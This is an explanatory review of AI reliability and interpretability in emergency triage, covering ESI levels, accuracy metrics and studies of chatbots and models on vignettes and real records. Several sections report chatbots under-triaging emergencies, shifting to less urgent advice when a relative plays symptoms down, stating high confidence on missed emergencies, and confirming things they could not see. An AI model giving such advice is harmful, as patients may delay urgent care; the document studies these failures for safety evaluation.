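# Reliability and interpretability failures of AI systems in emergency medicine

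## Triage, time to treatment and where AI enters

Emergency medicine treats illness and injury that cannot wait for an appointment. Patients often arrive faster than staff can see them, so emergency services first sort them by how urgently each needs care. This sorting, called triage, is a quick judgement made before diagnosis. In hospitals, a nurse usually makes it from the patient's complaint, appearance and vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen).

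Clinicians can now use two kinds of artificial intelligence in that judgement or in the steps around it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text and produces text in reply to a prompt. A classifier takes structured data such as vital signs, a signal such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), or an image such as a scan, and returns a category or a risk score. Both kinds make errors (the reliability problem), and most give clinicians no direct way to see how they produced an answer (the interpretability problem). In an emergency, someone has to notice a wrong answer while there is still time to act on it, which is harder when they cannot see how the system produced it.

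### From the first question to definitive care

Suppose a 63-year-old woman feels a sudden, tearing pain between her shoulder blades. She has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, but nobody knows it yet.

The patient first decides whether she has an emergency. She may ask a chatbot, which means an LLM can be involved before any professional is. If it suggests a strained muscle, she may stay at home. If she calls an ambulance, a dispatcher ranks the call by urgency, and software that analyses the call may propose a category. The ambulance crew can record an ECG, which a classifier can analyse.

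At the hospital, a nurse gives her a triage level, and either kind of AI may be involved in this step. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to predict the level from age, sex, vital signs and a pain score, using 133,198 visits to a Korean university hospital. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave language models nurses' written notes from a children's hospital and asked them for a level.

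Then she waits for a physician and a computed tomography (CT) scan. A classifier may analyse the scan before the radiologist reads it and move it up the reading list, and an LLM may summarise her record or suggest diagnoses. The last step is definitive care, which treats the cause and for many dissections means surgery. A delay at any step delays the next. An error at home can do the most harm, since no nurse is there to see her get worse.

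### The triage scales

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to triage patients. The nurse asks four questions in order: does the patient need a life-saving intervention now, is the situation high-risk, how many types of resource will the visit take, and do the vital signs warrant reconsidering the triage level?

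| ESI level | What puts a patient there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate life-saving intervention | Cardiac arrest, anaphylaxis |
| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Chest pain that suggests a heart attack, signs of a stroke, fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, probably needs two or more types of resource | Blood tests and a CT scan |
| 4 | Stable, probably needs one | An X-ray only |
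| 5 | Stable, probably needs none | A repeat prescription |

Two different blood tests count as one resource because both are laboratory work, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. For adults, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should prompt a second look.

Levels 1 and 2 therefore depend on the danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 depend mostly on the expected workload. A model that assigns level 4 instead of the correct level 3 has probably misjudged the number of tests needed, but one that assigns level 3 instead of the correct level 2 may leave a patient with a dissection in the waiting room. Nurses also find the boundary between levels 2 and 3 hard to judge. The handbook cites research that puts their accuracy on the high-risk question at about 43%.

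Other countries use the Australasian Triage Scale, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, the Manchester Triage System or the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, which all have five levels and a target time for each. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* (Tsiftsis, Tasioulis and Bampalis, 2025) lists the Canadian targets for seeing a doctor as immediate, 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The ESI handbook sets no target times, so the delay caused by a wrong ESI level depends heavily on how full the department is that day.

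### What a wrong level costs

Researchers score a triage decision against a reference standard, a judgement or outcome they treat as correct. Under-triage assigns a lower priority than the standard requires, and over-triage assigns a higher one. An under-triaged patient waits behind people who are less ill. Over-triage delays everyone behind the patient because, as Tsiftsis and colleagues describe, people with lesser problems fill the treatment area and sicker ones cannot get in. The over-triaged patient has little reason to complain, and her own record will not show the harm to others.

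*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how under-triage delays care. It covers 5,929 patients at 21 emergency departments in northern California. Of the 480 with an aortic dissection, 30% were under-triaged to a middle level. The researchers adjusted for age, vital signs, main complaint and other differences. Under-triaged patients waited 46 minutes for a CT order, compared with 37 for correctly triaged patients, and 48 minutes rather than 31 for an order of beta-blockers, drugs that ease the strain on the aorta. They spent 359 minutes in the department before admission or transfer, compared with 295.

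Sax and colleagues did not measure deaths, so the harm from an extra 64 minutes is uncertain. Older studies that the paper cites put mortality at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin, for dissections in the part of the aorta near the heart. Multiplying that rate by the delay could mislead, because patients who look less ill at the desk may differ from the others in ways that the adjustment missed. The results for bleeding around the brain are mixed. For under-triaged patients, CT scans were ordered only 2.4 minutes later and drugs to lower blood pressure 33 minutes later, but the benefit of giving those drugs so early is uncertain.

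For heart attacks, by contrast, under-triage made little difference to how soon tests were ordered. Among 4,534 patients with the type that shows clearly on an ECG, 16% were under-triaged to a middle level, but their times to ECG and blood-test orders differed by less than a minute from those of correctly triaged patients. Nurses in all 21 departments followed a protocol for a rapid ECG, so the typical order came within five minutes whatever the triage level. The study could not reliably measure the time until doctors opened the blocked artery. A fast test for everyone with suspicious symptoms seems to have made the triage level nearly irrelevant. If so, a triage model's errors should do the most harm in conditions that have no such test. The researchers suspect that these include sepsis, stroke and hidden injuries as well as dissection, though they did not test this.

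Evidence on the harms of over-triage is less direct because it comes from studies of crowding. *Emergency department crowding*, a systematic review, collected studies that linked crowding to later artery opening in heart attacks, later antibiotics and more deaths in hospital. In *Effect of crowding on length of stay for common chief complaints*, patients with high-acuity conditions stayed 197 minutes when the department was crowded and 135 when it was not. *Estimating the waiting time of multi-priority emergency patients with downstream blocking* cites an estimate that Ontario would have about 150 fewer deaths a year if the average wait were under an hour.

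None of this isolates over-triage as the cause. Departments also fill up because admitted patients have no ward bed, and *Five Level Triage vs. Four Level Triage in a Quaternary Emergency Department* found that this blockage nearly doubled waits overall, but increased them by roughly 25–30% for patients with the two most urgent codes. Over-triage plausibly makes these delays worse, but these studies don't show by how much.

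### How often nurses get it wrong

Any claim about AI triage needs a human baseline. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest American one, covering 5.3 million adult visits to the same 21 departments from 2016 to 2020. The team wrote an algorithm that used each record to judge the triage level against the care the patient turned out to need. A patient at level 3 counted as under-triaged if a critical intervention followed, such as mechanical ventilation or certain emergency drugs, and as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two types of resource. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the algorithm's classifications agreed with them in 96% of cases.

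By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, underestimating urgency in 3.3% and overestimating it in 28.9%. A third of the under-triaged visits, 57,794 or about 1.1% of the total, met the team's stricter definition of a meaningful error. Of the patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses placed 65.9% in level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but had received level 4.

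After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and under-triage rates differed threefold between departments. A model trained on triage levels that nurses assigned in the past may learn these patterns as well as sound clinical judgment.

Triage is less accurate for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covered more than a million visits and found that nurses triaged 34.1% of children correctly, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%, as MDedge reported. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Two-thirds of pediatric mental health triage scores inaccurate* reports a similar pattern for children with mental health complaints at 15 US emergency departments, with over-triage in 57% of visits.

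These rates are somewhat unfair to nurses, because the algorithm had information from the whole visit while the nurse had only the first few minutes. The adult study also covers version 4 of the index, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023. A comparison with AI should hold nurses and models to the same standard, but often it does not. Song and colleagues and Aljohani and colleagues both scored their models by agreement with the level that staff had assigned, so a model that copied every human mistake would have received a perfect score.

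### The accuracy measures, in 10,000 visits

Suppose a department sees 10,000 patients, 300 of them critical, and a classifier flags those it scores as high-risk. It flags 90% of the critical patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the non-critical patients unflagged (its specificity). The table compares the classifier with nurses using ESI, applying the nurses' sensitivity and specificity from the 2023 study to the same 10,000 patients.

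| Per 10,000 visits, 300 critical | Invented classifier | Nurses using ESI version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 65.9% |
| Specificity | 85% | 83.4% |
| Critical patients caught | 270 | 198 |
| Critical patients missed | 30 | 102 |
| False alarms | 1,455 | 1,610 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 11% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really are critical. Here it is 270 out of 270 + 1,455, or about 16%, so about five alarms in six are false. This happens despite a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% because non-critical patients are so common that the 15% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the critical patients flagged correctly. If 3,000 of the 10,000 patients had been critical, the same classifier would have had a positive predictive value of 72%. A test set with many severe cases can therefore make a model look far more useful than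 it will be at the triage desk.

The invented 3% is close to life. If the 57,794 meaningful misses in the 2023 study are the 34.1% of critical patients whom nurses placed too low, there were about 169,000 critical patients in all, or 3.2% of visits. Nurses then caught about 112,000 of them among the 963,000 people at levels 1 and 2, a positive predictive value near 12%. (The paper prints 3.3 for this figure and 0.4 for its negative counterpart. Neither fits the counts, and both are probably mislabelled.)

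Sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches some of the 30 missed patients but adds to the 1,455 false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen critical patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-critical one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example contains 300 × 9,700 = 2.91 million such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.90 ranks about 2.62 million of them correctly. The AUC alone doesn't show how many alarms a nurse will face on a shift.

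AUC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. Among the 1,725 flagged patients, the true rate is 16%. If the classifier gives them an average risk of 60%, it overstates their risk almost fourfold. Its AUC can still be excellent, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

Weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters, such as a nurse and a model, beyond what chance would produce:

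κ = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E)

Here O is the observed share of cases for each pair of levels, E is the share expected if the two raters assigned levels independently at their usual rates, and w is the penalty. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between levels, so a one-level disagreement has a penalty of 1 and a four-level disagreement has a penalty of 16. In the example there are only two categories, so the weights cancel. The classifier agrees with the truth in 85.15% of visits, compared with 80.8% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.23. A rule that called every patient non-critical would agree in 97% of visits but have a kappa of zero.

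The same problem arises with five triage levels. Song and colleagues' main model came within one level of the staff's choice in 91.6% of cases, but a program that always answered "3" would have done nearly as well, because 89.5% of the patients in their data were at levels 2, 3 or 4. The model's weighted kappa of 0.434 better reflects what it had learned.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

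An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its full calculation. For example, the HEART score for chest pain assigns 0 to 2 points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), and a clinician can check the sum by hand. The score can still be wrong about a patient, but the clinician can see how many points each item contributed.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Song and colleagues use the word "interpretable" in their title, and they chose a random forest over a more accurate model partly because they judged it easier for clinicians to understand. But a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, more than anyone at a triage desk will read. The team's explanations were largely post-hoc. They shuffled one input at a time across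 patients, measured how far agreement fell, and found that the model depended most on the pain score, followed by age and systolic blood pressure. That ranking describes the model's behaviour over thousands of visits. It doesn't explain to the nurse why the woman with the torn aorta got a 3. Whether explanations of single cases accurately describe what the model did is a separate question.

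## Written test cases: what chatbots advise in simulated emergencies

If a woman with a torn aorta asks a chatbot about her back pain, researchers will rarely see the conversation or learn what happened to her. They instead test chatbots' advice with vignettes, short cases they write themselves. Physicians agree in advance how urgent each case is, and researchers compare the chatbot's advice with the physicians' answer. They can repeat a case many times, or change one sentence and keep the rest.

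### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The service answers health questions and invites users to upload medical records and data from health apps. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York ran what they call the first independent evaluation of the service, which *Nature Medicine* published on 23 February.

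The team wrote 60 vignettes across 21 specialties. Using guidelines from 56 medical societies, three physicians independently rated the urgency of each on a four-level scale: stay at home and monitor, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The vignettes came in pairs. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs or blood results. The team sent each vignette to the chatbot in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport.

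ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels and badly at the extremes. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reports that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. (Some press accounts give 48% and 35% as the failure rates. On this scale an emergency can only err downwards and a non-urgent case only upwards, so those figures look like the shares that the chatbot got right.)

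The chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well. It missed others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood dangerously acidic, and asthma that was progressing to respiratory failure. For both, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, its explanation listed early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. A physician might have noticed the contradiction, but a patient probably would not have.

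The safeguard for suicide risk also failed. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct users in high-risk situations to the 988 crisis line. In the test, the alert appeared less reliably when users described a suicide method than when they had suicidal thoughts but no method in mind, even though a specific plan signals more immediate danger.

The 52% figure is based on only four of the 60 vignettes, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the Mount Sinai team's released data and found that only these four have an unambiguous emergency label. Each had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 (51.6%) advised care that was not urgent enough. The figure therefore excludes the stroke and allergy cases, which the chatbot got right. If the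 64 responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 63%, but they cover only two diseases, so the uncertainty about emergencies in general is much larger.

### When someone plays down the symptoms

Suppose the woman adds that her husband thinks she has pulled a muscle. His opinion is poor evidence about her aorta, but comments like it had the largest reported effect in the Mount Sinai test. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) for a shift towards less urgent advice in borderline cases.

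An odds ratio multiplies odds, so 11.7 does not mean eleven times as many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers to borderline cases give the less urgent level when nobody plays the symptoms down. The odds are then 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 11.7 gives 1.3 to 1, or 57% of answers. At the two ends of the interval, the same 10% would become 29% or 80%. Under any similar assumption, the effect is large but its size is uncertain.

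Some of these shifts may not be errors. The answer key accepts two adjacent levels for 24 of the 60 vignettes. If those are the borderline cases, an answer could still count as correct even though it moved down a level for a bad reason.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the same weakness in another model. They ran all 16 released versions of each symptom-only vignette, asthma and ketoacidosis, through two general-purpose models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in all eight versions without the belittling comment, but in only one of the eight with it. For asthma, it did so in five of the eight versions without the comment and two of the eight with it. Each version was run only once and there were only two cases, so the results can't rank the models, but they do suggest that the problem affects some models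 other than ChatGPT Health, though not all.

Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but the Mount Sinai team noted that its confidence intervals were too wide to rule out clinically important differences.

### How much of the failure comes from the exam format

OpenAI welcomed the research but disputed its relevance. According to Digital Health Insights, a spokesperson said that the tool was built for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions, and that a single prompt does not reflect that use. OpenAI also told reporters that it keeps updating the model. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer does little to resolve the concern, because the chatbot still answers users who ask whether to go to hospital,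 which is a question about urgency rather than diagnosis or treatment.

The objection about format is more serious. The test prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and a numerical confidence score, using only the information in the message and asking no clarifying questions. The Mount Sinai researchers consider their test lenient because a real patient would leave out facts that the vignettes state clearly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients also misdescribe their symptoms, and that a chatbot can ask them questions.

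They first tested the format on 17 scenarios of their own, using five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models chose the correct level for 63.6% of patient-style messages with the exam instructions attached and 70.1% without them. Removing the instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.6.

A narrower experiment found a far larger effect. The researchers kept the text of one asthma case fixed and changed only the form of the answer, running each model 25 times per format. When GPT-5.2 had to answer with a letter, it chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, but in free text it recommended emergency care in all 25. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Chance can't explain the gaps, but because the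 experiment used only one case, it doesn't establish whether the same thing would happen in others. Later work on open-weight models has looked for where inside the model the effect arises.

These experiments had serious weaknesses. LLMs wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction. The ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than Mount Sinai's because the patient had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and had fruity-smelling breath. Every model got it right every time. The comparison changed the background instructions as well as the answer format. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text answers.

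The team then repeated the experiment with the original 60 vignettes and six models, and the overall result reversed. A second physician checked the patient-style rewrites against the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

| What the six models received | Answers within the accepted range, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
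| Original prompt with exam instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |

Removing the exam instructions from the original prompt, without rewriting the rest, barely changed overall accuracy. With the original prompt, the models missed an emergency eight times, all in their 12 answers to the symptom-only asthma vignette. Free text had corrected three models' answers on the team's own asthma case, but it made the measured result much worse on Mount Sinai's emergency vignettes.

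The 50% figure depends on a scoring decision. Every free-text miss was advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", and the judges chose the less urgent one. An appointment that afternoon could be hours too late for a patient whose breathing is failing, although a doctor who saw the patient at noon would probably call an ambulance. By the team's keyword count, 60% of free-text answers also made going to hospital conditional on something the patient should check or report. Telephone nurses give similar advice, which works only if the patient checks.

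The answer key is also open to dispute. A physician reviewed 24 free-text answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to score, and then returned to the 15 most contested. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one LLM judge about what the chatbot had literally recommended. But the physician's own choice of urgency level fell within Mount Sinai's accepted range in only six. So most of the disagreement was about how urgent the case was rather than what the chatbot had written.

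These results do not show that the exam format caused ChatGPT Health's failures. The team tested general-purpose models because the product was not available in Australia, where they work. In Mount Sinai's data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the one version of each vignette that the team used, close to the other models' 81.8%, and missed one of the four emergencies. Its other 32 misses came from versions that the team did not run on the six models. The paper's earlier title attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability", and the researchers have since narrowed this to "not only model capability". The narrower claim seems about right. Format can change the result a great deal, in a direction that nobody has yet managed to predict, so a rate measured in a single format deserves little weight.

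### Psychiatric, urological and orthopaedic emergencies

In psychiatric emergencies, vital signs and blood tests often help little, so a chatbot must judge urgency from what people write. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 112 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 786 wrong answers across all levels, 763 were too urgent. When the correct advice was an assessment within a week, the models gave it 19.6% of the time. ChatGPT Health had shown the opposite pattern, doing best at the middle levels of urgency.

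The models ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, the same trade-off as moving a classifier's threshold. When the researchers adjusted each model's cutoffs to correct for its bias, accuracy rose and the models still caught as many emergencies, but they tested this only on new wordings of the same cases.

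The models rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so the ratings would not have warned anyone of the misses. In their written reasons for those 23 answers, the models often described a severe deterioration but justified the lower level by the absence of a standard alarm sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence.

An LLM generated these vignettes and a psychiatrist screened them. Among the 50 clinicians who rated the cases, pairs of raters agreed on the level only 63% of the time on average, so some of the models' "errors" are disputable. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, on Mount Sinai's vignettes. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to the emergency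 cases, all of them in the symptom-only versions, while another product under-triaged in 52% on the same four cases.

The urology test avoids two of the objections to Mount Sinai's method, because the models answered in free text and specialists scored the answers. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, entered 50 Chinese-language vignettes into the web versions of six current models, three times each and without further instructions. Two urologists classified each of the 900 answers as advising an immediate emergency department visit, a routine outpatient visit or observation at home. The urologists almost always agreed, and 89.1% of the answers matched the reference level. Half the vignettes were emergencies, so sending every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies.

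Four of the six models recognized every emergency in every run. Kimi missed the emergency in one of 75 responses, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in five. The test included only 25 emergencies, so even if they were a random sample of real ones, a model with no misses could still have a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

In one of the cases Claude missed, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus, and a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly and needs surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and suggested a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if the pain, swelling or fever got worse. Both urologists thought this advice could falsely reassure the patient.

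Some answers gave the correct triage level but also included unsafe advice. In a case of paraphimosis, in which a retracted foreskin gets stuck and cuts off the blood supply, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 told the patient to go to the emergency department. They also gave detailed instructions for pushing the tissue back by hand, which both urologists judged unsafe, partly because repeated attempts could delay treatment. DeepSeek missed no emergencies, but 8 of its 150 answers contained an error that the urologists rated as dangerous. This was the highest count of any model, though the differences between models could be due to chance. Across all six models, 3.1% of answers contained a dangerous error.

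Testing a chatbot only once per vignette can also mislead, because it may give different advice to two patients who enter identical words. The health assistant Ant Afu gave the same triage level in all three runs for 96% of vignettes, but Claude did so for only 78%.

The orthopaedic study found many more misses and tested how the wording around a case affects them. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) 80 shoulder and elbow cases. Of these, 24 had a red flag, a feature that calls for urgent evaluation, such as signs of an infected joint or a loss of blood supply. They kept the medical content the same but varied whether the prompt told the model it was addressing a patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic surgeon.

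ChatGPT failed to recommend timely urgent care in 10 of the 24 red-flag cases with the patient prompt, 6 with the physician prompt and 3 with the surgeon prompt. The misses were most frequent for patients, the readers least able to notice them. But the numbers are small. The odds ratio between patient and surgeon prompts was 5.0, with an interval from 1.2 to 21.5, and the difference between patient and physician prompts could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran each combination only once. They also counted an answer as a miss if its reassurance might delay care, even when it used urgent wording elsewhere. This is a stricter standard than most of the other tests used.

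In the same study, 20 pairs of vignettes differed by a single clinical detail, such as fever, a history of cancer or weakness in the arm. In six pairs, the advice did not change when it should have. The model's most common error was not raising the urgency when the researchers added a red flag.

ChatGPT missed 10 of 24 emergencies in one specialty test and none of 25 in the other. The urology team used a newer model, another language, other diseases, no special instructions and a looser definition of a miss. Any of these could explain the difference, but the two studies can't show which does.

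### From a written case to a real patient

Whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the triage by choosing the facts that matter. Few people in a crisis write messages as complete as the ones in these tests. Mount Sinai's asthma patient counts her inhaler uses, and the typical message in the psychiatric test ran to 564 words and contained every detail needed to assign the correct level.

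Real patients also ask questions that text alone can't answer. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) observed 73 skin-cancer patients practising a 14-step dressing change on a mock wound, with a researcher playing the part of a voice assistant. The patients asked 171 questions, 160 of which needed an answer. For 67 of these (41.9%), such as "Is this the tape?", knowing the procedure was not enough, because the answer depended on what the patient was holding, had already done or could see.

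The researchers later put the questions to seven LLMs. Given only the conversation, the models made an error in 68% of answers on average. Adding the full procedure and a clinical handout lowered this to 55%, though the best model still erred in 39%. The added procedure also led 35 answers to move on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one, and stopped only 7 from doing so. Some answers confirmed objects that the model could not see. A clinician's reference answers, by contrast, described the tape or explained how to tell whether a dressing was large enough, so that patients could check for themselves.

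The researchers repeated the test with a partly newer set of models and explicitly told the models not to assume facts they had not received, but the models still erred in 47.5% of answers. An LLM did most of the scoring, and changing a dressing is not an emergency. But the same difficulty seems likely when a frightened relative asks whether someone's breathing looks normal, whereas a vignette would state the breathing rate.

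Follow-up questions might recover some missing facts, as OpenAI argues, but single-message tests can't show whether they do. Lin describes a British trial in which chatbots did much worse when real people described the cases to them. *SIM-UT* (2026) offers a cheaper alternative to such trials, in which simulated users hold multi-turn conversations with triage chatbots in several languages. The simulated users are modelled on real users in low- and middle-income countries and behave realistically, sometimes adversarially. Test designers still have to decide what those users know and how they express it.

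The mix of cases matters as much as the conversation. Suppose a chatbot misses half of all emergencies that resemble Mount Sinai's asthma and ketoacidosis cases, and 2% of textbook ones. It would miss about 7% of emergencies overall if one in ten were the subtle kind, and 26% if half were. The vignette results would be the same either way, and nobody has published the mix of emergencies that people bring to ChatGPT Health.

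Harm also depends on what people do with the advice. A patient may ignore correct advice, or go to hospital despite wrong advice because the pain is unbearable. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of tools that mostly differ from these chatbots, includes a study in which 53% of people whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Under-triage rates in the review ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because studies defined under-triage differently.

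A single vignette can therefore establish that a failure exists, provided the error recurs when others repeat the test. The Fournier answer gives developers a specific error to fix, and testers can add the belittling comment to every case. Measuring how often such failures harm people requires cases from real patients.

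## Tests on real emergency department records

In a retrospective study, researchers give a model the notes that staff wrote about real patients, then compare its answers with what staff decided at the time or with what happened later. The answers don't affect any patient's treatment, so researchers can test many models on thousands of visits. The notes are as incomplete and uneven as they are in practice, but as with vignettes, a professional has already chosen which facts to write down.

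In an early study from the University of California, San Francisco in 2024, an LLM read 10,000 pairs of patient histories and picked the more urgent patient in 89% of them, Healthcare Dive reported. The two patients in a pair always had different triage levels. Choosing between two such patients is easier than assigning a level to one patient, which was the task in later studies.

### How often models and staff agree

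*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026) tested seven LLMs on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, where physicians rather than nurses assign the ESI level. The researchers turned each record into a short English summary with the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where the physician had noted them. Using the same prompt for every model, they asked for an ESI level, a clinic to refer the patient to, and a prediction of whether the patient needed admission.

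No model agreed closely with the physicians. DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest weighted kappa, 0.467, and gave the physician's exact level in 59.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa, 0.465, but was exactly right in only 43.6%. On this measure, a model that is often slightly wrong can score as well as one that is more often right but makes larger errors. The instant version of GPT-5 came last, with a kappa of 0.176. (The paper's abstract gives 61.7% accuracy for the best models and ranks Claude Sonnet 4 level with DeepSeek. Neither matches the detailed results, which give Claude a kappa of 0.402.)

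DeepSeek also gave unusable answers for 9.6% of patients, such as the name of a clinic that did not exist. The researchers excluded these answers. Counting them as failures would lower DeepSeek's exact agreement to about 54%.

On average, all seven models chose more urgent levels than the physicians did, but they were still unsafe. The instant version of GPT-5 predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at identifying the affected organ but bad at judging severity. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for referrals to ophthalmology and 0.19 for referrals to the shock room. The researchers suspect that gaps in the recorded vital signs explain part of this. They did not publish results for each ESI level, so the number of level 1 and 2 patients that each model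 missed is unknown.

Results varied more widely in a German preprint, *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with nurses on 16,107 adults who walked into a university emergency department. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The top score came from a prompt that led the model through the assessment in structured steps, the only approach to reach substantial agreement. The researchers conclude that this kind of prompting matters more than the size or design of the model. If so, the single all-purpose prompt used in Thessaloniki may have lowered the scores there, although the two hospitals also differ in their patients and record-keeping. The models in the German study did badly on what looks like a simpler question, whether the patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care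 practice, with kappa never exceeding 0.30.

### How an accurate model can miss most emergencies

A single agreement figure can hide the errors that matter most. The table shows a hypothetical model's answers for 1,000 patients. The rows show the ESI level staff assigned, and the columns show the level the model assigned.

| Staff's level | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 | Model: 5 | Total |
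|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 33 | 75 | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 510 | 20 | 0 | 540 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 265 | 5 | 290 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The exact matches on the diagonal total 850 (2 + 33 + 510 + 265 + 40), or 85% accuracy. The model's rating is within one level of the staff's for 993 of the 1,000 patients. But of the 120 patients staff put in levels 1 and 2, the model puts only 38 there. It assigns the other 82, or 68%, to level 3 or 4, where they would probably wait. Accuracy is still high because 815 of the 850 matches are in levels 3 to 5.

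Weighted kappa does not reveal the problem either. The average squared disagreement is 0.171, compared with 0.996 expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 0.171/0.996 = 0.83, which is almost perfect agreement on the scale that Nedos and colleagues use. Of the 82 misses, 75 are patients moved from level 2 to level 3, and kappa penalises each of these no more than a confusion between levels 4 and 5.

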